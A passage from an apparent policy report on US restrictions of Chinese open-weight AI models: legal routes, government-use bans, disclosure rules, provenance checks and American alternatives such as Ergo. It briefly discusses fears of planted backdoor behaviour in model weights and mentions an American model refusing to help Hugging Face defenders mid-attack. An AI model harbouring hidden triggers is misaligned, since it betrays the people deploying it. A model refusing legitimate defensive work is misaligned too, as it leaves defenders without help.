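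No court has decided whether a model's weights are informational material. A published set of weights is a finished file used mainly to produce text, but the government could argue that an agent able to break into a network is more like a machine than a book. The Treasury also reads the exemption as excluding works that do not yet exist when the parties make their deal. On that reading, the exemption might protect a download of Kimi K3 but not Moonshot's API, which generates each answer after the customer asks for it. That distinction would fit the evidence on data risks fairly well, since only the API sends text to China.

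### An act of Congress

Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a separate law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a very broad one on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have banned imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after it became law. It would also have banned many kinds of joint research and the export of American AI technology to China. People who broke the import ban could have faced criminal penalties under export control law, including up to 20 years in prison.

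The bill is clearer about new downloads than about copies already in the country. It also does not specify how much an American company would have to change a Chinese model before it no longer counted as Chinese technology. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

Any later bill would face the same problem. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks how a ban would apply to an American company running a model on its own servers, a start-up's improved version, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A law aimed at cloud companies and download sites would be easier to enforce than one aimed at every user, but it would leave most private copies alone.

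Just Security suggests that American companies with complaints about stolen intellectual property should go to the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can keep infringing goods out of the country. This probably wouldn't work for downloaded models. In a 2015 case about digital models of teeth, a federal appeals court held that the commission's power over imported "articles" covers physical objects, not electronic transmissions. Congress would have to change that law before the commission could exclude a downloaded model.

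### The free-speech objection

Any of these routes could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. polispandit's *Banning What Beats Us* calls the resulting court fight the closest precedent for controlling published weights, because a court found that source code was protected speech and the government backed down.

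The rulings that treat code as speech are limited precedent for protecting model weights. The best-known ruling, from 1999, lost its force when the appeals court agreed to hear the case again, although another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in 2000. Both courts relied on the fact that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, which nobody does with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights. In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but let the government restrict what the code does, as long as the restriction didn't burden much more speech than necessary.

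American users and hosts would have a better claim than Moonshot, because foreign companies operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans do have a right to receive foreign material. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

The most relevant recent case is TikTok's. In 2024 Congress required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously. It accepted that the government had good reason to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users. That reasoning would probably support a ban on DeepSeek's own app, but downloaded weights send no data to China. To ban the weights, the government would have to cite another danger, such as hidden behaviour,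 and it has no public example of that from a Chinese developer. A ban based on the models' censored answers about Taiwan would be even harder to defend, because the government would be restricting speech over its political content.

### Earlier bans and a product that can be copied

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms companies. In 2012 another House committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. The committees see the same pattern in the spread of drones from the Chinese company DJI. With telecoms equipment, drones, connected cars and TikTok, the government found a point in the supply chain that it could control.

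| Product | Main restriction | Where the government applied it | Products already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE equipment | From 2022, no approval for new equipment | Communications regulator | Congress funded a $5 billion replacement programme |
| TikTok | 2024 act requiring a sale | App stores and hosting companies | Users kept the app, and a new joint venture took over its US business in 2026 |
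| Connected cars | 2025 ICTS rule | Importers and carmakers | Earlier model years can stay on the road |
| DJI and other foreign drones | From December 2025, no approval for new models | Communications regulator | Owners can keep flying approved models |

Anyone can copy model weights from a site outside the United States. The weights don't pass through a port, need no regulator's approval and keep working even if the developer no longer exists. The committees add that a company can change and rename a model before building it into other products, which makes the original much harder to trace than a radio on a tower.

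They are probably right about tracing, but the comparison with Huawei exaggerates how hard models are to replace. A company can replace a model without sending workers to remove equipment from cell towers. DoorDash expected even its hardest replacement to take six months at most.

A ban would also be easiest to enforce on the largest models and would barely work on small ones. Few individuals own enough chips to run Kimi K3, so most American users get it from a cloud company, which would probably stop offering it if the law required that. But a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and can run on a good home computer.

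A company could get around a ban by renaming a Chinese model, even a large one, much as Cursor sold a retrained Kimi model as Composer 2. An investigator who had both models' weights could often match them easily. But a company that sells only access to a model keeps the weights private, so an investigator would need a court order, an informant or an answer from the model that happened to reveal its origin. A ban would also give companies a new reason to hide where a model came from.

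### The debate over a ban in 2026

Officials had considered restrictions well before Kimi K3. In the summer of 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Another proposal would have required American companies hosting the models to guarantee that the models were secure and accept liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped both proposals. The government also considered issuing official warnings about the models and taking Entity List action against several Chinese laboratories.

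A committee of officials approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in June in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. So the committee's approval isn't enough to get a company listed if the White House puts relations with China first.

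On 14 July, three days before Moonshot unveiled K3, a senior White House official did not rule out executive action on open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). K3's results made the question urgent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent linked it to the distillation allegations, which Moonshot denies, saying "Open source is not open season on American IP." Officials suggested an emergency declaration, limits on government purchases, disclosure requirements, and warnings from intelligence agencies and financial regulators.

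Axios reported on 20 July that support for a ban was growing, partly because some of its opponents had left the government. But one of its sources expected something "slower and more durable", in which purchasing rules, threats of listing and public warnings would persuade companies to choose American models. The government could start this sooner than a ban and would have less to defend in court, because warnings don't prohibit anything. It could also avoid proving its case, since a bank might drop a Chinese model because its regulator seemed uneasy, even if nobody had found a fault in it.

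David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, almost immediately accused the leading developers of closed models of protectionism, writing that they "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' sources said that major AI companies or their allies had every few months brought officials proposals to restrict open models.

In public, though, most of the industry opposed a ban. On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies argued that a ban would raise costs for American start-ups while their foreign competitors kept access to the models. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies published a letter defending open-weight models. OpenAI also signed, although it sells closed models and could gain customers from a ban.

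Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts that the companies signed purely on principle. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Replit, a coding company that also signed, builds on other developers' models and benefits from price competition between them. OpenAI may fear a precedent for the government deciding which models a company can offer, weeks after Anthropic had to switch off two of its own. The signatories could still be right, but these interests make their number weaker evidence for their position.

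Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that he opposed banning open models, calling such a ban protectionist and ineffective. He wanted tighter chip controls, action against distillation and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejected the letter's claim that wide access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Just Security suggests that Anthropic's position would in practice still remove its Chinese competitors, since the government could use unproven distillation claims to exclude them.

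White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spent weeks discussing what to do. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After the industry objected, the White House backed off for the time being. In August it left open models out of its new AI framework, which relies on developers' voluntary cooperation (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

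The restrictions made public after that were narrower. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that a bill that advanced in Congress in early September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In October the government published an order, dated 24 July, requiring civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). In mid-October Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no general commercial ban and no Entity List action over distillation, but predicted that limits on government suppliers would make other companies more cautious.

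One of the twelve recommendations in the House committees' November report would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). This would affect some private companies, such as electricity suppliers, but not others, such as online shops.

On 24 November the Commerce Department added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies affiliated with Megaspeed to the Entity List (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026)). The department acted because it suspected the companies of diverting advanced chips to China, not as a step towards banning Qwen. Americans can still legally download Alibaba's models.

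### The Chinese response

Chinese officials call the restrictions discriminatory. In June the foreign ministry accused the US of stretching the idea of national security and abusing the Entity List, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). After the US published its order against DeepSeek in October, the commerce ministry said such actions disrupt normal business and undermine fair competition. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that the ministry demanded their withdrawal and promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, but did not say what those measures would be.

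Chinese commentators also doubt that a ban would work. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) cites Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, who called American companies' use of Chinese models a natural market choice and said restrictions would be hard to enforce. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in publishing such views, but American critics of a ban also say it would be hard to enforce.

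China screens foreign models itself, which weakens its complaint about discrimination. Anyone offering an AI model to the Chinese public has to submit it to China's internet regulator and show that it meets strict rules on content. Just Security argues that the US could reasonably set its own entry condition, as long as it tested American and Chinese models for the same dangers.

### What a ban would gain and cost

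A ban would reduce the risk that companies obeying it would use models with planted behaviour. It would also keep those companies from becoming more dependent on Chinese developers, who could change their licences or stop publishing new models. These benefits matter most in power grids, weapons systems and similar settings, where a narrower rule could achieve most of them. A ban on the weights would add little protection for users' data.

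A ban would do even less about foreign hackers, who would keep their copies. American defenders would lose a tool that Hugging Face needed during an attack, when an American model refused to help. Defenders could use other models, and closed developers could give trusted security teams versions with fewer limits, but a defender has little time to apply for special access in the middle of an attack.

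The harm to American companies would depend on how they use the models. Customers who only buy access might lose little, since American models now compete well on cost per task. Companies that have retrained a Chinese model or need to run one privately would lose more, because they would have to switch to an American open-weight model. The best of those is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a real loss but often a manageable one.

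Companies would also lose bargaining power. Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Forlini that Chinese models could put some pressure on prices, and American developers did cut theirs in the summer of 2026. Y Combinator's letter cites a survey in which nearly half of the founders who replied used open-weight models in their products. The survey figure doesn't separate Chinese models from others and covers only founders in Y Combinator's network, so it doesn't show how many companies a ban would hurt. American companies' competitors in Europe and Asia could keep using Chinese models despite a US ban.

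A ban without an exception for research would deny researchers access to the weights of Chinese models, which closed models rarely offer. Outsiders have used downloaded weights to measure DeepSeek's censorship and insecure code, and they need weights to search for backdoors. Losing access would make it harder to find the hidden behaviour that the ban's supporters fear. University groups also train Chinese models in their own experiments because they can't afford to build a large model from scratch.

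Just Security instead proposes requiring every capable model to pass safety tests before it can enter the American market, covering hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. This would answer the charge of protectionism, and CAISI has shown that it can test Chinese models without their developers' help. But Just Security also expects the government to withdraw a model if later tests reveal a flaw, and nobody can withdraw weights from private machines. In practice, the tests would control only which models American companies can host and sell, which is about as much as a ban could achieve.

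## Bans on government use, and disclosure rules

The US government can keep Chinese models out of its own offices more easily than out of the market, because it only has to refuse to buy them. By early December 2026 the law barred the Defense Department from using AI from any Chinese developer, but the main order for civilian agencies covered only DeepSeek. Both rules are easy to apply to a chatbot or a model sold under its own name, but much harder to apply to American software built on Chinese weights. A plan to make private companies disclose their Chinese models would have the same problem.

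### How far a ban can reach

The narrowest ban keeps an app off government devices. In January 2025, within days of R1's release, the US Navy told its staff not to use DeepSeek. An agency can enforce such a rule by blocking the app and the website, which also stops what officials type from going to servers in China.

A wider ban is possible under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets the homeland security secretary, the defense secretary or the director of national intelligence order agencies to exclude a supplier. Agencies then cannot buy the supplier's products or renew contracts for them, and contractors cannot use them, according to *4.2303 FASCSA orders*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The standard contract clause limits the restriction on contractors to work on the contract itself.

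The widest ban is Section 889 of an earlier defence act. Since 2020, it has stopped agencies from signing contracts with companies that rely on Huawei or ZTE equipment, even if those companies use it only for work unrelated to the government.

For example, a device ban doesn't affect a consulting firm that writes reports for a federal agency. A FASCSA order against DeepSeek would stop the firm's analysts from using DeepSeek on those reports, but not on work for other clients. A rule like Section 889 would make the firm choose between using DeepSeek and keeping its government business.

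### Rules already in force

In April 2025 the House select committee on China suggested barring agencies and contractors from procuring Chinese AI models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. That December, Congress barred the military and its contractors from using such models in Section 1532 of the annual defense act. The ban covers DeepSeek, its backer High-Flyer, and more generally AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The defense secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, evaluation and some military work, such as counterterrorism. The ban can also apply to companies on certain government lists, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

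Section 6604 of the same act directs the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, Legis1 reports.

In an order dated 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used its power under FASCSA to require civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove their products. The order became public in October, a couple of days after DeepSeek released a new model (Chen, 2026, *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*). It does not apply to national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions. The director of national intelligence issued the first public FASCSA order in September 2025, against the software company Acronis, according to Inside Government Contracts, so agencies have little experience applying these orders, especially to a model that anyone can copy.

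The DHS order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). An American chatbot that runs on DeepSeek's weights clearly fits that description. It is less clear whether the order covers vLLM, a widely used program that runs models from many developers and includes code DeepSeek published to speed up its own models. Read literally, the order could bar an agency from using vLLM even to run an American model, though DHS probably didn't intend that.

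The DHS order leaves civilian agencies free to use other Chinese models. In September 2026 Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. The order would not have stopped this, but Section 1532 would have if the website had belonged to the Pentagon.

### Bills that would close the gap

The No Adversarial AI Act would extend the civilian ban to all AI from foreign adversaries. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, introduced it in June 2025 with the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi. Agencies could make exceptions only with approval from Congress and the White House budget office, according to MeriTalk. Moolenaar welcomed DHS's order when it became public and said his bill would build on it, according to the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From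 Federal IT Systems* (2026).

EcomCrew's *Bipartisan Bill Would Permanently Bar Chinese AI From U.S. Federal Agencies* reported that the bill would have a federal council publish a list of banned models and update it every 180 days. Developers can replace models faster than that, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 after three months, so a list of developers would stay useful for longer than a list of models.

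This bill and another House proposal, the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

Listing banned models or developers leaves it unclear how to treat Composer 2, which the American company Cursor developed from Kimi's weights. Section 1532 covers AI from Chinese companies, but Cursor could argue that Composer 2 is its own. The U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee addressed this problem in its defence bill for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Section 1651 of the bill names Chinese companies and also covers derivative models, including those made by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization and merging.

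### Applying the definition to a product built on Kimi

Suppose the ban covers Moonshot and an American company sells the Pentagon a tool that answers questions about contracts. The company could have used Moonshot's Kimi in several ways.

| What the company did | Are Kimi's weights in the product? | Derivative model? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored Kimi's weights in fewer bits | Yes, rounded | Yes, by quantization |
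| Trained Kimi further on old contracts | Yes, altered | Yes, by fine-tuning |
| Averaged Kimi's weights with those of another version | Yes, blended | Yes, by merging |
| Trained an American model on Kimi's answers | No | Yes, by distillation |
| Wrote the tool's ordinary code with Kimi's help | No | Probably not, since the code is not a model |

Quantization is the easiest case, because the company changes only how precisely it stores each weight. Fine-tuning can change every weight, as it did with Composer 2. Cursor said that only a quarter of the computation came from the base model, but that would not help its case if the law sets no minimum share.

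Merging combines the weights of models with the same structure. If a weight is 0.50 in Kimi and 0.40 in another company's retrained version, a merge that gives Kimi a 20% share would set that weight to 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.42. The company could merge the result with a third version, and then a fourth, until Kimi's share was tiny. A workable rule would have to specify when the merged model stops being a derivative.

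Distillation is the hardest case because the finished product contains none of Moonshot's weights, and the company may have used only a few thousand of Kimi's answers. A strict reading of the definition could also include American models that the government wants agencies to buy. Nvidia, for example, trained its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models in 2025 partly on answers from DeepSeek's R1. The web contains more and more text generated by Chinese models, so a developer could train on some of it without knowing. Congress could avoid most of these problems by covering only deliberate distillation above a certain volume.

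As the last row shows, a ban can cover work outside the definition of a derivative model. Code written with Kimi's help is not a derivative model, but a contractor that wrote it for the government would still have used a banned model.

Section 1634 of the Senate bill would also make large AI contractors disclose more. It applies to companies that have Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million and that either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a developer that has. When they bid, these companies would have to report on the security of their supply chains and on any worrying behaviour by the models, such as deception. They would then have to confirm every 90 days that the information was still correct. The Pentagon could also make a contractor get information from the model's developer. Nvidia or OpenAI could probably supply it, but a contractor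 using Qwen would have to ask Alibaba for it.

None of this was law by mid-October. The full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, and negotiators often drop or rewrite provisions that appear in only one version.

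### States and other countries

US states acted before Congress did. Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices on 31 January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. A Kansas law passed that year also covers other AI platforms from countries of concern. In January 2026 Texas extended its ban to more Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. These rules mainly protect states' own devices and networks, so a Texas company with no state contracts can still run these companies' models.

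Governments abroad also started with DeepSeek's app, though for different reasons.

| Place | Measure | Main target | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Data protection order, January 2025 | DeepSeek's service to the public | Not covered |
| Taiwan | Ban in the public sector, February 2025 | Use by government bodies | Unclear |
| Australia | Government security direction, February 2025 | DeepSeek products, apps and web services on government systems | Probably covered on those systems |
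| South Korea | Blocks at several ministries, and a pause in new app downloads, February 2025 | Officials and new users | Not covered by the download pause |
| Germany | Request to Apple and Google by Berlin's data protection regulator, June 2025 | The app | Not covered |
| Czech Republic | Warning from the cybersecurity agency, July 2025 | DeepSeek's services in government and critical infrastructure | Exempt if run locally, without contact with DeepSeek |

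Italy's regulator acted after DeepSeek's companies told it they did not operate in Italy and were not subject to European law. The Berlin regulator objected to transfers of users' data to China. South Korea let downloads resume in April 2025, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

The Czech agency's warning covered DeepSeek's services but explicitly exempted published DeepSeek models that run locally, as long as their code is open to inspection. The Pentagon's ban does not distinguish between services and weights. This is easier to justify for a military, which has to worry about hidden behaviour in the weights as well as where its data goes.

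### The House investigation

The most detailed official study of private companies' use of Chinese models is the report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee published on 20 November 2026. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and Moolenaar, began the investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which develops Cursor. At first they said they were investigating national security and cybersecurity risks from developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax (House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026)). By July they had added economic security (House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026)).

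Over seven months the committees collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. They also received classified briefings, consulted leading AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with agencies, companies and academics. The committees asked where the models came from, how their developers had trained them and how companies obtained them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

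The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee reached five main findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
- Companies choose the models for their cost, performance and flexibility, and the US has no open-weight alternative that matches them on price and performance.
- Much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.
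- China is deliberately using open release to make other countries dependent on its models, and its developers have begun to charge more for them.
- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss some of them.

The company records are good evidence of how three firms use the models, but not of how common such use is, because the committees chose companies already known or suspected to use them. The finding about extracted capabilities relies heavily on American developers and intelligence agencies, and the public evidence for it is weaker than the committees suggest. Part of the report is classified, so outsiders cannot check all of the evidence.

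The recommendations call for building American alternatives, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit distillation and working with allies. Another group, headed "Know What Is Running", covers tracking which models are in use. This follows from the first finding, since an agency or power company cannot remove a risky model, or judge whether it matters, until it knows where the model is.

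An inventory would be most useful if it recorded each model's version, parent model and host, and the data and systems it can reach. Otherwise, a Qwen model that sorts restaurant reviews would look the same on the list as a Qwen agent that can change settings in a power plant.

### The plan to make companies disclose

Two days before the House report came out, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder idea, making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the government or would become a formal rule.

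Moolenaar welcomed the plan, arguing that some risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure. The Chinese embassy said that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances".

A disclosure rule would need to define precisely what counts as using a Chinese model. Airbnb could easily disclose that its customer service assistant uses Qwen. It is less clear whether a company should list a model that one engineer tested for an afternoon, or a Chinese model inside software it bought from someone else. If every such use counted, so many companies might have to post a notice that customers would ignore it.

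The government would also need legal authority, and companies could challenge the rule as compelled speech. A close precedent is a 2010 law that required companies to investigate whether their products contained minerals that funded armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some had to state on their websites that their products had not been found to be "conflict free". A federal appeals court struck down that requirement in 2014 and again in 2015, partly because the phrase implied moral blame. A plain statement such as "Our assistant uses Qwen, a model made by Alibaba" would be easier to defend, although officials who say they want to name and shame companies would make that defence harder.

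Tracing was also difficult under the minerals law. In the first year of reporting, most companies said they could not determine where their minerals came from, even though minerals are physical goods with suppliers and shipping records.

### Checking where a model came from

A regulator with access to a company's files could identify an unmodified model by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so the regulator could check whether the hash of the company's file matches that of the file on Hugging Face. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so the regulator would have to compare the weights themselves to identify a modified model.

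Evidence is weaker when investigators can only test a service from outside. A retrained model normally keeps the original model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If a service reports how many tokens it charged for, an investigator can send it unusual strings of text and compare the counts with Kimi's. A match would justify further questions but wouldn't prove that the service's model was built on Kimi, because developers sometimes borrow a tokenizer without using the model. Asking the model what it is isn't conclusive either. DeepSeek V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, probably because its training data included ChatGPT's answers.

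These methods are little help with distillation. Records of what a developer trained on would be much better evidence, but the developer controls them. Any disclosure rule therefore depends largely on companies telling the truth, backed by audits, whistleblowers and penalties for lying. Kimi K2.5's licence requires large commercial users to display the model's name, yet Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi K2.5.

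Federal contractors have less reason to risk breaking the rules, because a contractor that knowingly lies to get paid can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. The standard clause for FASCSA orders requires contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into information they already have, but not to conduct an audit, and to report a banned product within three business days of finding it. An honest contractor could therefore still sell an agency software that contains DeepSeek if its supplier had not disclosed it.

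### The effect on contractors, and the objections

Many contractors will probably go further than the rules require. A company that is allowed to use Kimi for private customers but not for the Pentagon has to keep two sets of tools, train its staff to use the right one and prove that nobody mixed them up. Dropping Kimi everywhere may cost less, especially if an American model can do the work at a similar price. Supporters of the bans would call this a success, while critics would object that the government had not shown the products to be dangerous.

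Disclosure could also punish the wrong companies. A firm that runs Qwen carefully on its own servers would have to post a notice, while a competitor that used a Chinese model without knowing it, or lied about it, would look safer. Hackers could also use public notices to prepare attacks against the particular model a company's agents use. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid that problem and still let the government know where the models are used, but it would give customers no information and put less pressure on companies to switch.

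The bans could also hinder the government's own testing. CAISI found the weaknesses in DeepSeek's models by running their weights. It is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, so it would seem to need an exception to the DHS order to test DeepSeek's next model. The Pentagon's rules already allow waivers for evaluation, and giving civilian researchers the same permission would have little downside.

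## American alternatives and China's limits on its own exports

If American companies lost access to Chinese open-weight models, they could use Amazon's Ergo instead for much of their coding and agent work. Amazon released Ergo only on 1 December 2026, and most other American open-weight models are far weaker. China could also restrict the supply. In October it proposed export controls on AI technology that would cover its largest models, although the draft would let companies keep publishing weights with little delay.

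### Ergo and the other candidates

Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, reports that Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about twice as many active parameters, so it needs roughly twice as much computation per token. Raschka lists Ergo at 323 and Kimi at 337 on the Progress Index.

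Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models when Ergo launched. The main test, AI SWE, consists of software tasks from Amazon's businesses, which Amazon kept out of Ergo's training data. The other three tests below are public, and all scores are out of 100.

| Model | Developer | AI SWE (held-out) | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 65.4 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 70.0 |
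| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 58.6 | 77.9 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab, US | 51.3 | 67.3 | 12.9 | 45.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 44.3 | 69.5 | 36.9 | 62.2 |
| Large 4 | Mistral, France | 39.4 | 59.1 | 30.1 | 57.8 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 28.1 | 56.6 | 5.1 | 49.7 |
| Beam | Reflection, US | 26.4 | 42.0 | 4.5 | 48.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
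| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 85.3 | 71.3 | 65.2 | 69.5 |

Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's internal tests but lost on eight of the nine public ones. Moonshot may have tuned Kimi to public tests, which would fit the longer lags other researchers found on private benchmarks. Amazon's tests may also favour Ergo because Amazon trained it for its own kind of work, even if the exact tasks were new to the model. Outsiders cannot check this because Amazon keeps the tasks private.

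Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Amazon's cloud, compared with $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot. The costs per task are much closer, at $1.41 for Ergo and $1.58 for Kimi on AI SWE. Ergo probably used many more tokens, or got a smaller discount on cached input. Dividing by the success rates gives the cost of each solved task:

Ergo: $1.41 / 0.654 ≈ $2.16

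Kimi K3.1 Pro: $1.58 / 0.586 ≈ $2.70

Amazon also says that Ergo did these tasks at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). That implies about $14 per task for Opus. On 100 tasks, a company would save about $1,270 by choosing Ergo but would have 20 more failures. Ergo is therefore cheaper only if each extra failure costs less than about $64 to find and fix, and $64 may pay for less than an hour of a programmer's time.

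The other American models would be weaker replacements. Reflection's Beam, released on 16 October, scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and ranked tenth among open-weight models, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the October version of that index.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters (HKU SPACE's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart*). Its near-zero scores suggest that it handles long agent tasks badly, but it can do other work. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, it scored 78.7, while the other open-weight models scored between 81.9 and 89.0.

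OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted to "get AI into the hands of the most people possible" (Fortune, 2025). The larger version has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active. It could replace a small Qwen model that summarises customer calls, but it is too small to replace Kimi. The Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss has fewer conditions than Ergo's. Arcee, a San Francisco company, uses the same licence for its 399-billion-parameter Trinity-Large-Thinking, according to VentureBeat.

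A company that wants neither a Chinese nor an American supplier could use Large 4, a trillion-parameter model whose weights Mistral released in October. It trails GLM-5.3 on all four tests in the table.

### Who pays for a model given away

Amazon can afford to give away Ergo, its open-weight model, because it sells the computing that people use to run it. Its Bedrock service also hosts models from Moonshot, MiniMax and Qwen (eWeek's *Amazon Bedrock Adds 18 Open-Weight Models*), so Amazon earns money even when a customer picks a Chinese model. Ergo brings in customers who don't want a Chinese model. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that customers had asked Amazon for an open-weight model from a US provider.

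Ergo also helps Amazon sell its own chips. It runs at more than 400 tokens per second on Amazon's Trainium3, and at 2,200 in a preview that adds a second chip (Millward, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, 2026). Anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face, but TechCrunch questioned how easy they would be to run elsewhere at first (Slashdot, *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*, 2026).

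Amazon's licence for Ergo protects its hosting business. Companies can run, change and redistribute the model without paying a fee. But a company that sells access to it needs a separate agreement with Amazon if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months, the same threshold as in Kimi K3's licence. This requirement covers Microsoft, Google and probably most of the larger independent hosts, so competition between hosts may lower Ergo's price less than it lowers the price of DeepSeek's models.

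Nvidia profits from almost any popular open model that people run on its chips. It optimised Nemotron 3 Ultra for NVFP4, a 4-bit format that its Blackwell chips handle directly. It also put about $800 million into a $2 billion funding round for Reflection, according to Particle News. Reflection publishes its weights but keeps its data and training methods private, and plans to earn money by selling AI systems to companies and governments.

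FutureSearch estimates that Reflection spends about $150 million a month renting computing from SpaceX, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. The rent alone would use up $2 billion in a little over 13 months. Amazon and Nvidia can pay for open models for years with profits from their other businesses, so they are more dependable suppliers than a start-up that has to keep raising money.

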